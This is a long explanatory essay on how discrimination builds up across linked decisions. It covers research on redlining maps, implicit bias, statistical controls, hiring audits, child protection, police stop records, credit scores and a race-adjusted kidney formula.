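Areas with a D grade were already poorer than their neighbours, so the maps did not necessarily cause any gap that exists today. Aaronson and colleagues tried to isolate the maps' effect by comparing homes within a quarter of a mile of a boundary in 149 cities, but even there the two sides had differed before the maps existed. The team therefore laid a grid over each city and chose lines that HOLC had not used as boundaries. They gave the most weight to lines whose two sides had differed between 1910 and 1930 in the same ways as the two sides of the real boundaries. If the maps had no effect, the gaps across the real and imaginary boundaries should have kept changing in similar ways.

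Instead, home ownership on the D side of the real boundaries stayed about three or four percentage points below the C side until 1980, while the gap at the comparison lines soon closed. By the team's measure, the gap in house values grew from about 16 percentage points in 1930 to 27 in 1980, then shrank to less than 3 by 2010. The gap in the Black share of residents also widened, and in 1970 it was 11 percentage points larger than expected from the comparison lines.

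Neighbourhoods with a C grade did badly too. In 1930 hardly any Black people lived on either side of the boundaries between B and C areas, but the maps appear to have lowered home ownership on the C side, and by 2010 the gap in ownership there was larger than at the boundaries between C and D areas. The team suggest several explanations, including laws of the 1960s and 1970s that may have directed more lending to D areas than to C areas, but the data don't show which is right.

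The team estimates that, between 1950 and 1980, the maps caused 15% to 30% of the home-ownership gap between C and D areas and 40% of the gap in house values, and that other causes account for the rest.

The team believe the maps affected neighbourhoods by restricting credit. Owners who can't borrow against a house, or sell it to a buyer who needs a mortgage, have less reason to repair it, and its value falls. Some buyers in D areas turned to contract sales, in which the seller kept the title until the last instalment and a buyer who missed a payment could lose everything. The team also found lower credit scores on the lower-graded side decades later. But they did not observe lenders using the maps to refuse loans, and historians disagree about how many lenders ever saw them. In a later paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, the team accept that nobody may ever fully know how the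 maps affected credit.

### The reply from Fishback and colleagues

Fishback and colleagues argue that the maps mainly recorded conditions that already existed. They matched almost 300,000 addresses to the 1930 and 1940 censuses in nine of the ten largest American cities. In 1930, at least five years before the first map, house prices were 9% lower on what would become the D side of a boundary than on the C side. Prices on the D side declined further over the decade.

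Over 95% of Black homeowners in these cities lived in D areas, but 92% of the homeowners in D areas were white. Fishback's team found that the white D areas were better off than the Black ones. If the mapmakers had given Black neighbourhoods a D mainly because of race, the opposite should have been true, with many fairly prosperous Black areas getting the same grade as much poorer white ones. The team estimates that racial bias in drawing the maps explains at most 4% to 20% of the concentration of Black households in D areas.

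This figure does not contradict the estimates by Aaronson's team, because a grade could describe a neighbourhood accurately in 1938 and still make it harder to borrow there in 1950. The more direct objection is that if local estate agents knew which neighbourhoods were about to decline, they would have drawn the boundaries there and not along the comparison lines, which looked the same in the census. The gaps would then have widened even without the maps.

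HOLC mapped only cities with at least 40,000 people, so Aaronson's team could get a partial answer by comparing 27 mapped cities just above the cutoff with 26 unmapped cities just below it. Between 1930 and 1980, home ownership rose from 48% to 55% in the mapped cities and from 46% to 58% in the unmapped ones. Even if estate agents had correctly predicted which streets would decline, that couldn't explain why whole cities fell behind. But 53 small cities are limited evidence, and the effect may have been different in Chicago or New York.

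The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) may matter more than the Home Owners' Loan Corporation (HOLC) maps that gave redlining its name. *New Evidence on Redlining by Federal Housing Programs in the 1930s* (2021) reports that the FHA did not insure mortgages in the poor urban neighbourhoods where most Black city-dwellers lived. The FHA followed this pattern from the start, before HOLC drew its maps, and changed little afterwards. HOLC lent widely in these neighbourhoods. In 1940, Black households had 4.5% of HOLC's mortgages, which matched their share of non-farm homeowners, but only 2.6% of other lenders' mortgages.

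Historians agree that HOLC's work influenced the FHA's maps, but disagree about how much. Few FHA maps survive, so it is hard to check how closely the two sets matched across the country. The case for calling redlining legal discrimination doesn't depend on the answer, because the FHA had put race into its own manual in 1934. It remains uncertain how much of the later damage came from HOLC's grades.

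### How unequal conditions can produce attitudes

Rules that leave one group poorer may also change what people think of that group, as the United Nations memorandum of 1949 suggested. Pager and Shepherd trace a similar idea to the economist Gunnar Myrdal, who wrote in 1944 about a "principle of cumulation". Under this principle, discrimination increases a group's poverty and unemployment. Other people take these as signs of what the group is like and use the resulting stereotypes to justify more discrimination.

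In 2017 the psychologist Keith Payne and colleagues applied this idea to implicit bias, calling their account the "bias of crowds". One person's score on the Implicit Association Test often changes a good deal between sittings and predicts behaviour poorly, yet a region's average score is stable and correlates with racial disparities there. To explain this, they proposed that implicit bias is mostly a feature of places. A person who lives in a segregated city and sees Black people mainly in low-paid jobs is repeatedly reminded of the same associations, and the test detects whichever associations come easily to mind.

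In 2019 Payne and two colleagues compared present-day scores on a test of implicit bias with the 1860 census, the last before the United States abolished slavery. In counties where enslaved people had made up a larger share of the population, white residents showed more pro-white bias and Black residents showed less. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for people's openly stated attitudes. Measures of present-day inequality partly explained it, as one would expect if slavery shaped local conditions and those conditions then shaped attitudes.

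Paul Connor and Ellen Evers replied in 2020 that implicit bias is more likely to be a feature of individuals that the test measures badly. If the random error in one person's score is typically 0.3, the error in the average of 100 people's scores is only about 0.03. County averages would therefore be stable, and would correlate more strongly with other variables than individual scores do, even if bias were entirely a feature of individuals. Connor and Evers used real and simulated data to show that measurement error could account for each of the puzzles Payne and colleagues described.

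Their reply removes the main reason for thinking that bias must belong to places, but it doesn't explain away the link with slavery. Averaging makes a pattern easier to see but doesn't reveal its cause. White families in former slaveholding counties might have handed down their attitudes, whether or not inequality reinforced them. The counties also differ in many other ways, and the test-takers were volunteers rather than a representative sample. A better test would follow people who move between counties to see whether their scores change to match their new surroundings.

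### How statistical controls can hide discrimination

Researchers often look for discrimination by comparing groups after controlling for relevant differences. For example, if white and Black loan applicants have different approval rates, researchers compare applicants with similar incomes and credit histories and treat any remaining gap as possible discrimination. Pager and Shepherd warn that some of these controls may themselves result from discrimination. Earlier refusals by lenders can affect a person's credit history, just as a company's refusal to hire women limits how long any woman has worked there.

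Suppose a lender approves 80% of applicants with a good credit history and 20% of those with a poor one, whatever their race.

| | Applicants | With a good credit history | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1,000 | 700 | 620 |
| Black | 1,000 | 400 | 440 |

The gap in approvals between white and Black applicants is 18 percentage points. It disappears among applicants with the same credit history, so a researcher who controls for credit history would correctly conclude that this lender treats the two groups alike. But earlier discrimination may still have contributed to the gap. If earlier lenders refused good Black borrowers the loans that white borrowers used to build their credit histories, those refusals would account for some of the 18 points. Dropping the control wouldn't isolate their effect, because other causes may also have contributed to the difference in credit histories.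 The researcher can't tell from the loan file how much each contributed.

Pager and Shepherd report a similar result from a high-technology company, where racial differences in hiring over ten years disappeared once researchers accounted for how applicants had been referred. Pager and Shepherd take this as evidence that social networks may have mattered more than anything the company's staff did directly, though it could also be read as clearing the company.

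Fishback's figure of 4% to 20% measures only bias in drawing the maps, given the neighbourhoods as the mapmakers found them in the 1930s. It leaves out the effects of earlier discrimination. Fishback and colleagues attribute the poverty and crowding of the Black neighbourhoods to decades of discrimination in work, schooling and housing.

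## How discrimination at one decision carries over to the next

A lender who treats everyone with the same credit history alike can still pass on the effects of earlier lenders' refusals, and the size of those effects can't be measured from his loan file. In *Systemic Discrimination*, Bohren, Hull and Imas (2025) offer economists a way to measure them. They model a system of linked decisions, such as a teacher's grading followed by hiring at a first employer and then a second. An earlier decision can change a person's record or abilities before a later one is made.

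### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

In their October 2024 manuscript, Bohren and colleagues write *A*(*g*, *s*) for the decision about a person from group *g* with record *s*. The record is everything the decision-maker sees apart from the person's group, such as education and previous jobs. The groups are *w* and *b*, for white and Black. Direct discrimination occurs when the decision differs between people who have the same record but belong to different groups:

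τ(*s*) = *A*(*w*, *s*) − *A*(*b*, *s*)

This is differential treatment, and an ordinary audit study measures it.

To look further back, a researcher has to choose which other decisions to include. The researcher also chooses a reference qualification, *y*⁰, which describes people before those decisions affected them. Total discrimination is the difference between the average decisions, μ, for white and Black people with the same qualification:

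Δ(*y*⁰) = μ(*y*⁰, *w*) − μ(*y*⁰, *b*)

Systemic discrimination is the gap that would remain if the decision-maker applied a single rule to both groups. A gap can remain because discrimination elsewhere has given equally qualified people different records. Total discrimination is systemic discrimination plus average direct discrimination.

Suppose a town's garages used to turn away many Black applicants. As a result, 60% of white mechanics now have experience, compared with 40% of equally able Black mechanics. A new garage hires 30% of applicants with experience and 20% of those without, whatever their race. Out of 100 white applicants, it hires 18 of the 60 with experience and 8 of the other 40, a total of 26. Out of 100 Black applicants, it hires 12 of the 40 with experience and 12 of the other 60, a total of 24. The new garage doesn't discriminate directly, so the gap of 2 percentage points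 is entirely systemic.

Suppose the manager also cuts every Black applicant's chance of being hired by 4 points, to 26% with experience and 16% without. He then hires 20 of the 100 Black applicants, and the gap grows to 6 points. Direct discrimination accounts for 4 of those points and systemic discrimination for 2, but an audit study would detect only the direct part.

The split is less clear-cut if the manager's bias depends on the applicant's record. Suppose he treats experienced applicants alike but hires only 10% of inexperienced Black applicants. He then hires 18 of the 100 Black applicants, and the total gap is 8 points. If he treated everyone as he treats white applicants, the gap would be 2 points, so 2 points are systemic and 6 are direct. If he treated everyone as he treats Black applicants, he would hire 22 white and 18 Black applicants, so 4 points are systemic and 4 are direct.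 Both calculations are correct, and Bohren and colleagues also allow for averaging them, so a claim that half of a gap is systemic depends partly on which calculation is used.

### Misleading records and lost skills

The Black mechanics in this example are as able as the white ones, but their records make them look worse. Bohren and colleagues call this an informational source of systemic discrimination. If a first job had taught the white mechanics skills that the Black mechanics never had the chance to learn, the source would be technological, because the earlier refusals would have left the Black mechanics less able.

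A decision-maker who knows how misleading a record is can sometimes correct for that. For example, if police stop and charge Black people more readily, a judge could give less weight to a Black defendant's criminal record. This correction doesn't work when the record contains less information about one group.

Bohren and colleagues tested how missing information affects hiring in an online experiment. Recruiters saw the test scores and gender of two workers and chose one to hire. They hired 64% of the men and 36% of the women, although both groups had performed equally well. Hiring managers then assessed workers one at a time, but saw a worker's score only if a recruiter had picked that worker. Among high scorers, the managers hired men 24 percentage points more often than women, and the team attributes 9 of those points to the missing scores. Missing scores hurt these workers most because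 they had good results to show. Among low scorers, the gap was only 3 points and not statistically significant.

Lost ability needs a different remedy, because correcting the record won't restore it. Bohren and colleagues cite a French study of chess clubs, which had to include a minimum number of women in their teams. Women players across France improved, presumably because the quota gave clubs a reason to train women as well as pick them.

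People may also invest less in their skills because they expect discrimination. The December 2023 version of the paper by Bohren and colleagues describes an experiment in which 100 people chose how many simple counting tasks to complete for pay from two companies. One company paid members of group *b* 60 cents less than members of group *a* for the same measured work, while the other ignored the groups. Participants chose to do fewer tasks when assigned to group *b*, so they also earned less from the company that ignored the groups. Discouragement may explain this better than a calculation that extra work would earn them less, because the penalty was a fixed sum, which normally leaves the pay for one more task unchanged.

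### Getting the first job

The team measured systemic discrimination in a real labour market with what they call an iterated audit. Unlike an ordinary audit study, it also measures how an earlier decision affects an applicant's chances at a later one.

The researchers sent invented applications for entry-level sales jobs at American car-parts shops and dealerships. An earlier audit by the economist Patrick Kline and two colleagues had found that this industry had the largest racial gap in callbacks. Kline's team call discrimination across a whole company "systemic", but in the model used here it is direct. The applicants had distinctively white or Black names. Some had no experience, and others had held one similar job nearby.

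| | White names called back | Black names called back | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No experience | 25.6% | 13.2% | 12.4 points |
| One previous job | 31% | 27% | 4 points |

After the team adjusted for differences between cities, the gap between Black and white applicants without experience was 13 points. The evidence that experience narrows the gap is weaker, because the narrowing was significant only at the 10% level in the same analysis. If the narrowing is real, a first job helps Black applicants more than white applicants, but Black applicants have a harder time getting one.

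How much harder depends on the number of jobs available. The team counted local openings and found a median of eight. They also asked 107 hiring managers in the industry how often a callback leads to an offer. The answers averaged 55% for applicants without experience and 71% for those with it.

By a rough calculation from these figures, a white beginner has about a 14% chance of an offer from each application and a Black beginner about 7%. If employers decide independently, about 70% of white beginners and 45% of Black beginners would have at least one offer after eight applications, a gap of 25 points. After 40 applications, nearly everyone would have one, and the gap would shrink to about 5 points. Unequal callbacks therefore create the largest differences in experience where jobs are neither very scarce nor very plentiful.

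Bohren and colleagues estimate that, at the median number of openings, about half of the discrimination in the second round of hiring is systemic. They combined callbacks to invented applicants with a count of advertised jobs and managers' estimates of their own behaviour, rather than following real people from a first job to a second. The result shows that an audit of experienced applicants can miss a lot of discrimination, but the figure of one half is specific to this industry and these assumptions.

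### Letters of recommendation

Experience is easy to vary because an invented applicant either has a previous job or doesn't. Letters of recommendation can differ in thousands of ways, too many to test separately, so the team compared whole letters in their other field experiment.

Researchers gave ChatGPT invented résumés for science and engineering jobs, identical for men and women except for the name, and asked it to write reference letters. The letters differed in ways that earlier researchers had found in letters by human referees. In one, Matthew "independently" spearheaded projects, while in another, Emily "reliably" maintained software. The team then asked 296 hiring managers how likely they were to take each candidate forward and what wage they would expect to offer. The managers had a reason to answer carefully because the team used their responses to match them with real applicants.

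There were three kinds of application:

- a man's name with a letter written for a man
- a woman's name with the same letter, with only the name and pronouns changed
- a woman's name with a letter written for a woman.

Expected wages were 21% higher for men with men's letters than for women with women's letters. When women had the men's letters, the differences in expected wages and hiring ratings were not statistically significant. The letters therefore accounted for nearly all of the gender gap. They accounted for more than all of the gap in expected wages, because managers set these slightly higher for women than for men with the same letter.

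The team couldn't identify which words were responsible. Ratings of how much each letter emphasised ability, leadership, independence or standing out explained very little of the gap. A researcher who had controlled for those qualities would have wrongly concluded that the wording hardly mattered.

This is good evidence that managers respond to these differences in wording, but it doesn't measure how much real letters contribute to the gender gap. The experiment used only four candidates' names. After checking that ChatGPT's first letters showed the expected bias, the researchers asked it for more with a similar tone and vocabulary. Letters by human referees may differ less between men and women, or differ in other ways.

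### Can decision-makers correct for earlier discrimination?

If employers know that a record understates some people's ability, they might be able to adjust for it. Bohren and colleagues tested this in the December 2023 version of their paper by asking 208 hiring managers to rate résumés. A third of the résumés with white names listed entry-level experience, compared with a sixth of those with Black names. These proportions roughly followed the callback rates in Pager's Milwaukee audit, and the researchers told the managers about her findings.

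The managers still rated the Black applicants 0.46 points lower on a 10-point scale. Most of the gap came from the difference in experience, though the estimate for that part fell just short of statistical significance. Because every manager received the warning, the experiment can't show whether it helped.

Another experiment in the same version did include a comparison. The researchers randomly divided 100 workers into two groups and gave them a counting task. They altered the workers' scores so that they were on average one point too high for group *a* and one point too low for group *b*. They explained this to 300 raters and paid them for guessing the workers' true performance, but showed only some of the raters which group each worker belonged to.

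Raters who couldn't see which group each worker belonged to rated workers in group *b* 0.85 points below equally productive workers in group *a*. The gap was 0.46 points among raters who could see the groups and so could correct the scores.

Another 400 people then rated workers using the first raters' guesses in place of the scores. They received guesses only from raters who hadn't seen the groups, so nobody had corrected the bias. The gap was 0.95 points when these second-stage raters couldn't see the groups and 1.04 when they could. Seeing the groups had almost halved the gap at the first stage, but it didn't reduce the gap at the second. Bohren and colleagues suggest that the second-stage raters may have assumed the first raters had already corrected the bias.

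An employer reading a reference is in a similar position to the second-stage raters, but usually knows far less about the bias. Experienced recruiters might do better than people recruited online for a counting experiment, but they would need to know how much to correct for the bias.

### Child protection in Michigan

Real records can also show where a disparity arises, if researchers find a good substitute for matched applicants. In *Discrimination in Multi-Phase Systems*, Baron, Doyle and colleagues (2024) studied more than 200,000 reports of child abuse and neglect in Michigan. A hotline screener decides whether a report needs an investigation. If it does, an investigator visits the family and decides whether to place the child in foster care.

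Baron and colleagues wanted to compare Black and white children who faced the same risk at home. They measured risk by whether a child left at home would become the subject of another investigation within six months, which nobody can observe for children taken into care. But the agency assigns reports to staff more or less at random, so each screener or investigator handles a similar mix of families. The team therefore used the cases of staff with low placement rates to estimate how common the risk was among all reported children of each race, because nearly all of the children in those cases stayed at home, where their outcomes could be observed.

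Screeners sent reports about Black children for investigation 5 percentage points more often than reports about white children at the same risk. Investigators then placed Black children in care 1.7 percentage points, or 50%, more often. Over the whole process, a report about a Black child was 55% more likely to end in foster care. Screeners accounted for 13% to 19% of that disparity and investigators for the rest, so most of it arose at the final decision, unlike in the experiment with letters.

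The gap was almost entirely among children the researchers classed as at risk. Investigators placed 8.5% of the Black children in this group in care and 4.5% of the white children. Earlier studies in Michigan had found that at-risk children tend to do better in care, with fewer criminal convictions as adults. The researchers therefore suggest that white children may be the ones harmed, because investigators more often leave them in dangerous homes. They estimate that reducing placements of Black children to the white rate could widen the racial gap in adult convictions by 10%. A disparity like this shows that the agency treats two groups differently, but knowing which group is worse off requires further evidence.

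The measure of risk has a weakness, because a family can be investigated again only if somebody reports it again. If teachers and neighbours report Black families more readily, a Black child and a white child who are equally likely to face another investigation may not be in equal danger. The team found similar results with other measures of risk. They did not analyse discrimination by the people who report families, because most of those people don't work for the agency.

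Baron, Doyle and colleagues found in *Unwarranted Disparity in High-Stakes Decisions* that the agency's investigators recorded a race different from the one the family reported for 8–9% of Black and white children. These errors hid about a quarter of the disparity in placements. The team also found that earlier discrimination by hotline screeners affects policies that try to eliminate the disparity with algorithmic recommendations.

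### What "equally qualified" means

Baron, Goldstein and Ryan (2023), in *The Push for Racial Equity in Child Welfare*, reached a seemingly different conclusion about investigators. They found that Black children were much more likely than white children to be investigated, but that investigators removed similar shares of the Black and white children they investigated. The two studies are compatible if the investigated Black children were, on average, at lower risk than the investigated white children. Investigators who removed equal shares would then be treating Black children more severely than white children at the same risk.

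Bohren and colleagues illustrate the same problem with three imaginary economists who study whether doctors recommend cancer screening fairly. A nurse interviews each patient and writes a file for the doctor. Each economist holds a different factor constant.

| What the economist holds equal | Who is less likely to be offered screening |
|---|---|
| The nurse's file | White patients, by a modest amount |
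| What the patient tells the nurse | Black patients, by a small amount |
| Whether the patient has cancer | Black patients, by a large amount |

In this example, nurses describe white patients' family histories in more serious language. Doctors partly correct for this, so a white patient is less likely to get a recommendation than a Black patient with the same file. Black patients also know less about their relatives' illnesses because their families have had less contact with doctors. None of the three economists has made a mistake in measurement, but only the one who compares patients by their actual health takes this gap in knowledge into account.

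Economists use the term "bad control" for a control variable that discrimination has already affected, such as a borrower's credit history. In the model, whether a control is bad depends on the reference qualification, *y*⁰. If a researcher sets *y*⁰ equal to the record *s*, total discrimination equals direct discrimination, and the systemic part is zero by definition. If the researcher treats everyone as equally qualified at the start, total discrimination is the whole raw gap.

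Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination* describes a dispute over bad controls in research on mortgages. Three Federal Reserve economists found much less racial discrimination by lenders in 2018 and 2019 than an earlier study found in 1990. Both studies controlled for credit scores and debts, and the journalist Michael Hobbes mocked the newer one for removing "the influence of all of the other racist systems". His complaint doesn't undermine the finding about lenders, because lenders need to know whether a borrower can repay. But it is a fair objection to using the study as evidence that discrimination no longer affects who gets a mortgage.

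The choice of comparison can reverse the direction of a result. In the experiment with altered scores, the first-stage raters who could see the groups rated members of group *b* 0.46 points below equally productive members of group *a*. When Bohren and colleagues compared workers with equal scores, the same raters favoured group *b* by 0.66 points. A researcher doing an ordinary study of direct discrimination would have concluded that the raters were biased against group *a*, although they were only partly correcting an error in the scores that favoured group *a*.

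Critics can object that this gives researchers too much freedom to choose their answer. A researcher who starts from the raw gap will count every difference between groups as discrimination, including any that has other causes. Preferences are especially difficult. If women more often choose jobs with flexible hours and later earn less, a researcher can include the pressures behind that choice in the system or leave them out. Bohren and colleagues acknowledge that economists disagree about this. They reply that every study of discrimination, including an ordinary audit, has to choose a baseline, and that researchers should state theirs openly. Doing so makes results easier to interpret, but it doesn't settle which baseline is fair.

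An employer might also object to the word "discrimination". The garage that hires by experience alone didn't cause the unequal experience, and it has a legitimate reason to consider experience if that improves a mechanic's work. The model measures how much earlier decisions contribute to a gap, which doesn't by itself make the latest employer responsible. The measurement can still help direct a remedy. If most of the gap comes from beginners' first applications, checking how employers treat experienced applicants will do little to close it.

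Other critics could argue that researchers often start looking for discrimination too late. Baron's team compared children at equal risk of future maltreatment, but poverty can raise that risk, and earlier discrimination in jobs or housing may have contributed to a family's poverty. Comparing children at equal risk is a reasonable way to judge whether an agency protects them fairly, but it leaves out any discrimination that helped put them at risk.

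## How police, health, credit and admissions records take in discrimination

The Michigan child protection files that Baron's team studied cover only families whom somebody reported, so any bias in reporting affects the files before the agency makes a decision. Discrimination can affect who gets into a record, as here, and also what is measured about them and what is entered as the outcome. In a file used to train a model, these are the rows, the features and the labels.

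### Police stops and the people officers let pass

Police officers see far more people than they stop, and usually record nothing about the rest. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, showed how these missing records can hide discrimination in what officers do after a stop, such as using force.

Knox and colleagues sort police encounters by whom the officer would stop. If someone is committing an assault, the officer would stop that person whatever their race. If someone is jaywalking, the officer might stop a Black or Hispanic person but let a white person pass. In many encounters, the officer would stop nobody. In others, the officer may stop only a white person, but Knox and colleagues think these are rare and assume there are none.

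Suppose officers see 100 white and 100 Black people in the same circumstances. In each group, 20 appear to be committing a serious offence, 30 are doing something minor and 50 are doing nothing of interest. Officers stop everyone in the first category and use force on half of them, whatever their race. They also stop the Black people who are doing something minor, and use force on a tenth of them.

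| | People seen | People stopped | Force used | Force per stop | Force per person seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 100 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 10% |
| Black | 100 | 50 | 13 | 26% | 13% |

Officers used force on three Black people whom they would have left alone if those people had been white. But the police file contains only the stops, so an analyst would conclude that officers use force on white people almost twice as often as on Black people. The comparison misleads because all the white people in the file seemed to be committing serious offences, while most of the Black people did not.

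An analyst could fix this if the file recorded how serious each case looked to the officer. Police forms record some circumstances, but an officer's suspicion or sense of threat can influence both the stop and the use of force without appearing on the form.

Knox and colleagues derived a correction. They write ρ for the share of minority stops that officers would not have made if the person had been white:

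extra force per minority stop = recorded gap in force rates + ρ × force rate in white stops

In the example, the recorded gap is 26% − 50% = −24 percentage points, and ρ is 30/50 = 0.6. The formula gives −24 + 0.6 × 50 = 6 points, or 6% of the 50 stops. These are the three people the raw comparison missed.

The correction assumes that officers record every use of force and never stop someone only for being white. It also assumes that, once researchers account for the recorded circumstances, the minority and white people whom officers encounter are comparable. The stop records contain almost no information about ρ, so researchers have to estimate it from other evidence.

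None of this requires prejudice. An officer who doesn't dislike Black people but believes they carry weapons more often may stop them on weaker grounds, which affects police records in the same way. But someone still has to treat Black people differently, and the records then make that treatment harder to see.

### The New York estimates

Between 2003 and 2013, New York police recorded about 5 million stops under their stop, question and frisk policy. Most stops were of people who weren't white. The economist Roland Fryer used these records in a 2019 study of racial differences in police use of force, and Knox and colleagues reanalysed the same records.

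Knox and colleagues took ρ, the share of stops of Black people that would not have happened had the person been white, from two earlier studies. In the first, Andrew Gelman and colleagues compared stops with each racial group's previous arrests, by precinct and type of crime. Knox and colleagues calculated that differences in arrests did not explain 32% of stops of Black people. In the second, Sharad Goel and colleagues found that stops turned up evidence of the suspected crime for 3.8% of white people stopped and 2.5% of Black people stopped.

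The second pair of figures gives a minimum for ρ. Out of 1,000 stops of Black people, 25 succeeded. If officers had applied the standard they used for white people, they would have needed only about 658 stops to get 25 successes. The other 342, or 34%, are extra stops. If some of the extra stops also succeeded, there must have been more than 342 of them.

Police used force on Black and Hispanic people about 780,000 times in these years. The team used the lower estimate of ρ to calculate how many of those encounters would not have involved force if the person had been white.

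| | From recorded stops alone | After the correction |
|---|---|---|
| Any force, from laying on hands upwards | 75,000 | 307,000 |
| Handcuffing or more | 10,000 | 56,000 |
| Discriminatory share of all uses of force | 10% | 39% |

The article has since needed two small corrections. An *Erratum* (2020) changed one figure in the text, so that being Hispanic led to at least 22, not 26, extra cases per 1,000 stops of officers pushing someone against a wall. Without the adjustment for selection, the estimate was 2.4 and not statistically significant. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2026) reported in *Corrigendum* that a coding error had set ρ at 0.35 instead of 0.32 in some of the estimates for Black people. The corrected numbers differ slightly, but the conclusions are unchanged.

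*A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing* (2020) reanalysed the New York stops using a different method, which doesn't require estimating how likely an encounter is to become a stop but still needs some outside data. The results suggest that analyses that ignore selection may understate the effect of race on the risk of police violence by a factor of 10 or more.

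Evidence of unequal standards also comes from outside New York. In *A large-scale analysis of racial disparities in police stops*, Pierson, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2017) compiled data on over 60 million stops by state patrols in 20 states. They concluded that officers had searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker grounds than white drivers, based on how often officers searched each group and how often they found contraband. This finding concerns searches after a stop, so it doesn't provide a value of ρ for the stop itself.

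### Can stop records show discrimination at all?

Many studies of discrimination use records that an earlier, possibly discriminatory decision has filtered. In *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020) argue that such records can still be used to study discrimination in the next decision. Their main example is a prosecutor who reads a police report and decides whether to charge the person arrested. Any discrimination by the police in making the arrest happened before the prosecutor saw the case. A researcher with the same reports can compare charging decisions in cases that are alike except for the person's race.

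The comparison works under a condition called subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, race must be unrelated to how the prosecutor would have decided the case if the report had described the person as Black, or as white. The condition would fail if prosecutors also read witness statements that the researcher never saw, and white people's cases included such statements more often.

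In their reply, *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) argue that police records almost never meet this condition. If officers stop white people only for offences like assault, but stop minority people for jaywalking too, the two sets of stops will differ in ways the form doesn't record. The condition could then hold only if officers were as violent toward jaywalkers as toward people committing assault, or if one source of error happened to cancel another exactly.

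The reply is convincing when one officer makes both decisions within minutes, since the same suspicion affects both. It is much weaker against the prosecutor example, in which a different person decides from a written file. The two teams also partly measure different things. Gaebler and colleagues want to know whether the prosecutor discriminates among the people who reach him, which is direct discrimination at that decision. Knox and colleagues also count force used in stops that would not have happened without discrimination.

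The error can also go in either direction. According to *bias both ways*, a note on the dispute, the condition marks a boundary between two ranges of cases rather than a single exact point. Beyond that boundary, an analysis of recorded stops can overestimate one type of discrimination while underestimating another even more severely.

A more recent challenge is that different officers meet different people. If a rough officer patrols the blocks of a precinct where most residents are Black, and a gentler one patrols the whiter blocks, Black people will experience more force even if neither officer treats people differently by race. Both Fryer and Knox's team must assume that this doesn't happen after accounting for recorded circumstances.

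Leavitt, Bowers and Miratrix (2026), in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, tested how much depends on that assumption. They used New York stops of males aged 17 to 26 from the same years and compared encounters in the same precinct, season and shift and, when police had recorded it, the same smaller patrol area. They found a substantial racial disparity in force with ρ at 0.34. They then let the odds of meeting a minority person vary between encounters in the same setting.

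The result stopped being statistically significant once those odds could differ by a factor of 1.33. That difference is small. If one encounter had a 50% chance of involving a minority person, another would have a chance of about 57%. According to census data, 77% of the encounters took place in areas mixed enough to allow differences of this size, though the data can't show whether officers' routes produced such differences.

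Leavitt and colleagues warn against treating this as evidence that officers did not discriminate. Even beyond that point, most values compatible with the data still imply more force against minority people. The New York records therefore give good reason to distrust a low estimate based on stops alone, but the corrected figure of 39% depends on an assumption that nobody can check from police files.

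### Thin files in credit and medicine

A person's record can contain very little. Credit files grow as people borrow and repay, so someone whom lenders have refused, through redlining or for another reason, has fewer chances to build one. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used the files of 50 million anonymous Americans to study how sparse files affect credit scores. They inferred who belonged to a racial or ethnic minority from names and addresses.

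The researchers first had to deal with selective labels, which are outcomes known only for people whom an earlier decision let through or singled out. A mortgage lender never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. But most rejected applicants had other debts, such as credit cards and car loans, so the researchers checked whether these applicants fell at least 90 days behind on any of them in the two years after applying.

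The researchers judged the scores by the area under the curve, which is the chance that a score ranks a random borrower who repaid above a random borrower who defaulted. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. The value was 7% lower for minority applicants than for others, and 9% lower for applicants in the bottom quarter of incomes than for the rest.

Blattner and Nelson tested whether the formula behind a credit score causes this gap. It might, because US law bars lenders from using race and the formula is built mostly from white people's records. They built their own models from the files of about 365,000 applicants. Training a separate model for each group hardly narrowed the gap, and neither did giving minority applicants more weight.

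The contents of the files mattered more. Minority and low-income applicants more often had few loans, a short credit history, a past default or only one type of account. These differences explained about half of the gap. Much of the rest occurred among people with no recorded default, perhaps because some lenders don't report missed payments, or because these borrowers are more exposed to shocks that can't be predicted from any file.

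In a separate statistical model of mortgage lending, they estimated that the random error in minority applicants' scores was typically 2.2 times as large as in other applicants' scores. Suppose, for example, that borrowers' true reliability has a standard deviation of 1, and the error in one group's scores does too. A sensible lender would treat a borrower who scores 2 points above average as 1 point above average, because half of the variation in scores is error. If the error were 2.2 times as large, the lender would treat a borrower with the same score as only about a third of a point above average (2 ÷ (1 + 2.2²)).

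Reliable borrowers with thin files therefore struggle to prove that they are reliable, while unreliable ones benefit because lenders can't easily tell them from the average borrower. The researchers estimate that making scores equally precise would cut the gap in mortgage approvals by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants would correct rejections that were inefficient for the market as well as bad for the applicant. These estimates depend on the model's simplifying assumptions, but the simpler comparison of scores with later defaults also showed that scores were less accurate for minority applicants.

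People may have little credit history because earlier lenders were prejudiced against them, or because they are young, poor or recent immigrants. Whatever the cause, a refusal today makes their next application harder to judge, so the disadvantage can last even if nobody at the lender or the scoring company is prejudiced.

Medical records may come to hold too little data about a community in a similar way. Kuhlberg, Headen and colleagues (2020), in *Advancing Community Engaged Approaches to Identifying Structural Drivers of Racial Bias*, built a simulation with participants from a conference on data and Black lives. In it, deaths that a community blames on poor care reduce trust in doctors, so people go for fewer screenings. Hospitals then have fewer samples from that community to train diagnostic software on, and the software misses more cases. The simulation assumes that people take twice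 as long to forget these deaths as they do to forget successful treatment, because the participants judged from their own experience that the deaths are remembered longer. This is a plausible account of how past discrimination could affect who appears in medical data, but the team didn't measure how often it happens.

### A kidney formula that included race

Even a complete record can contain a measurement that differs by race. Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys filter blood by measuring the blood's level of creatinine, a waste product of muscle. A formula published in 2009, and widely used in American hospitals until recently, combined creatinine with age and sex, then multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black.

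The developers added this factor to make the estimate more accurate, because in the studies they used, Black participants had higher creatinine on average than other participants whose kidneys worked equally well. The formula did not require hostility toward Black patients, but it applied an average difference to everyone a clinic classified as Black. This raised their estimates, making their kidneys appear healthier than they would have without the factor.

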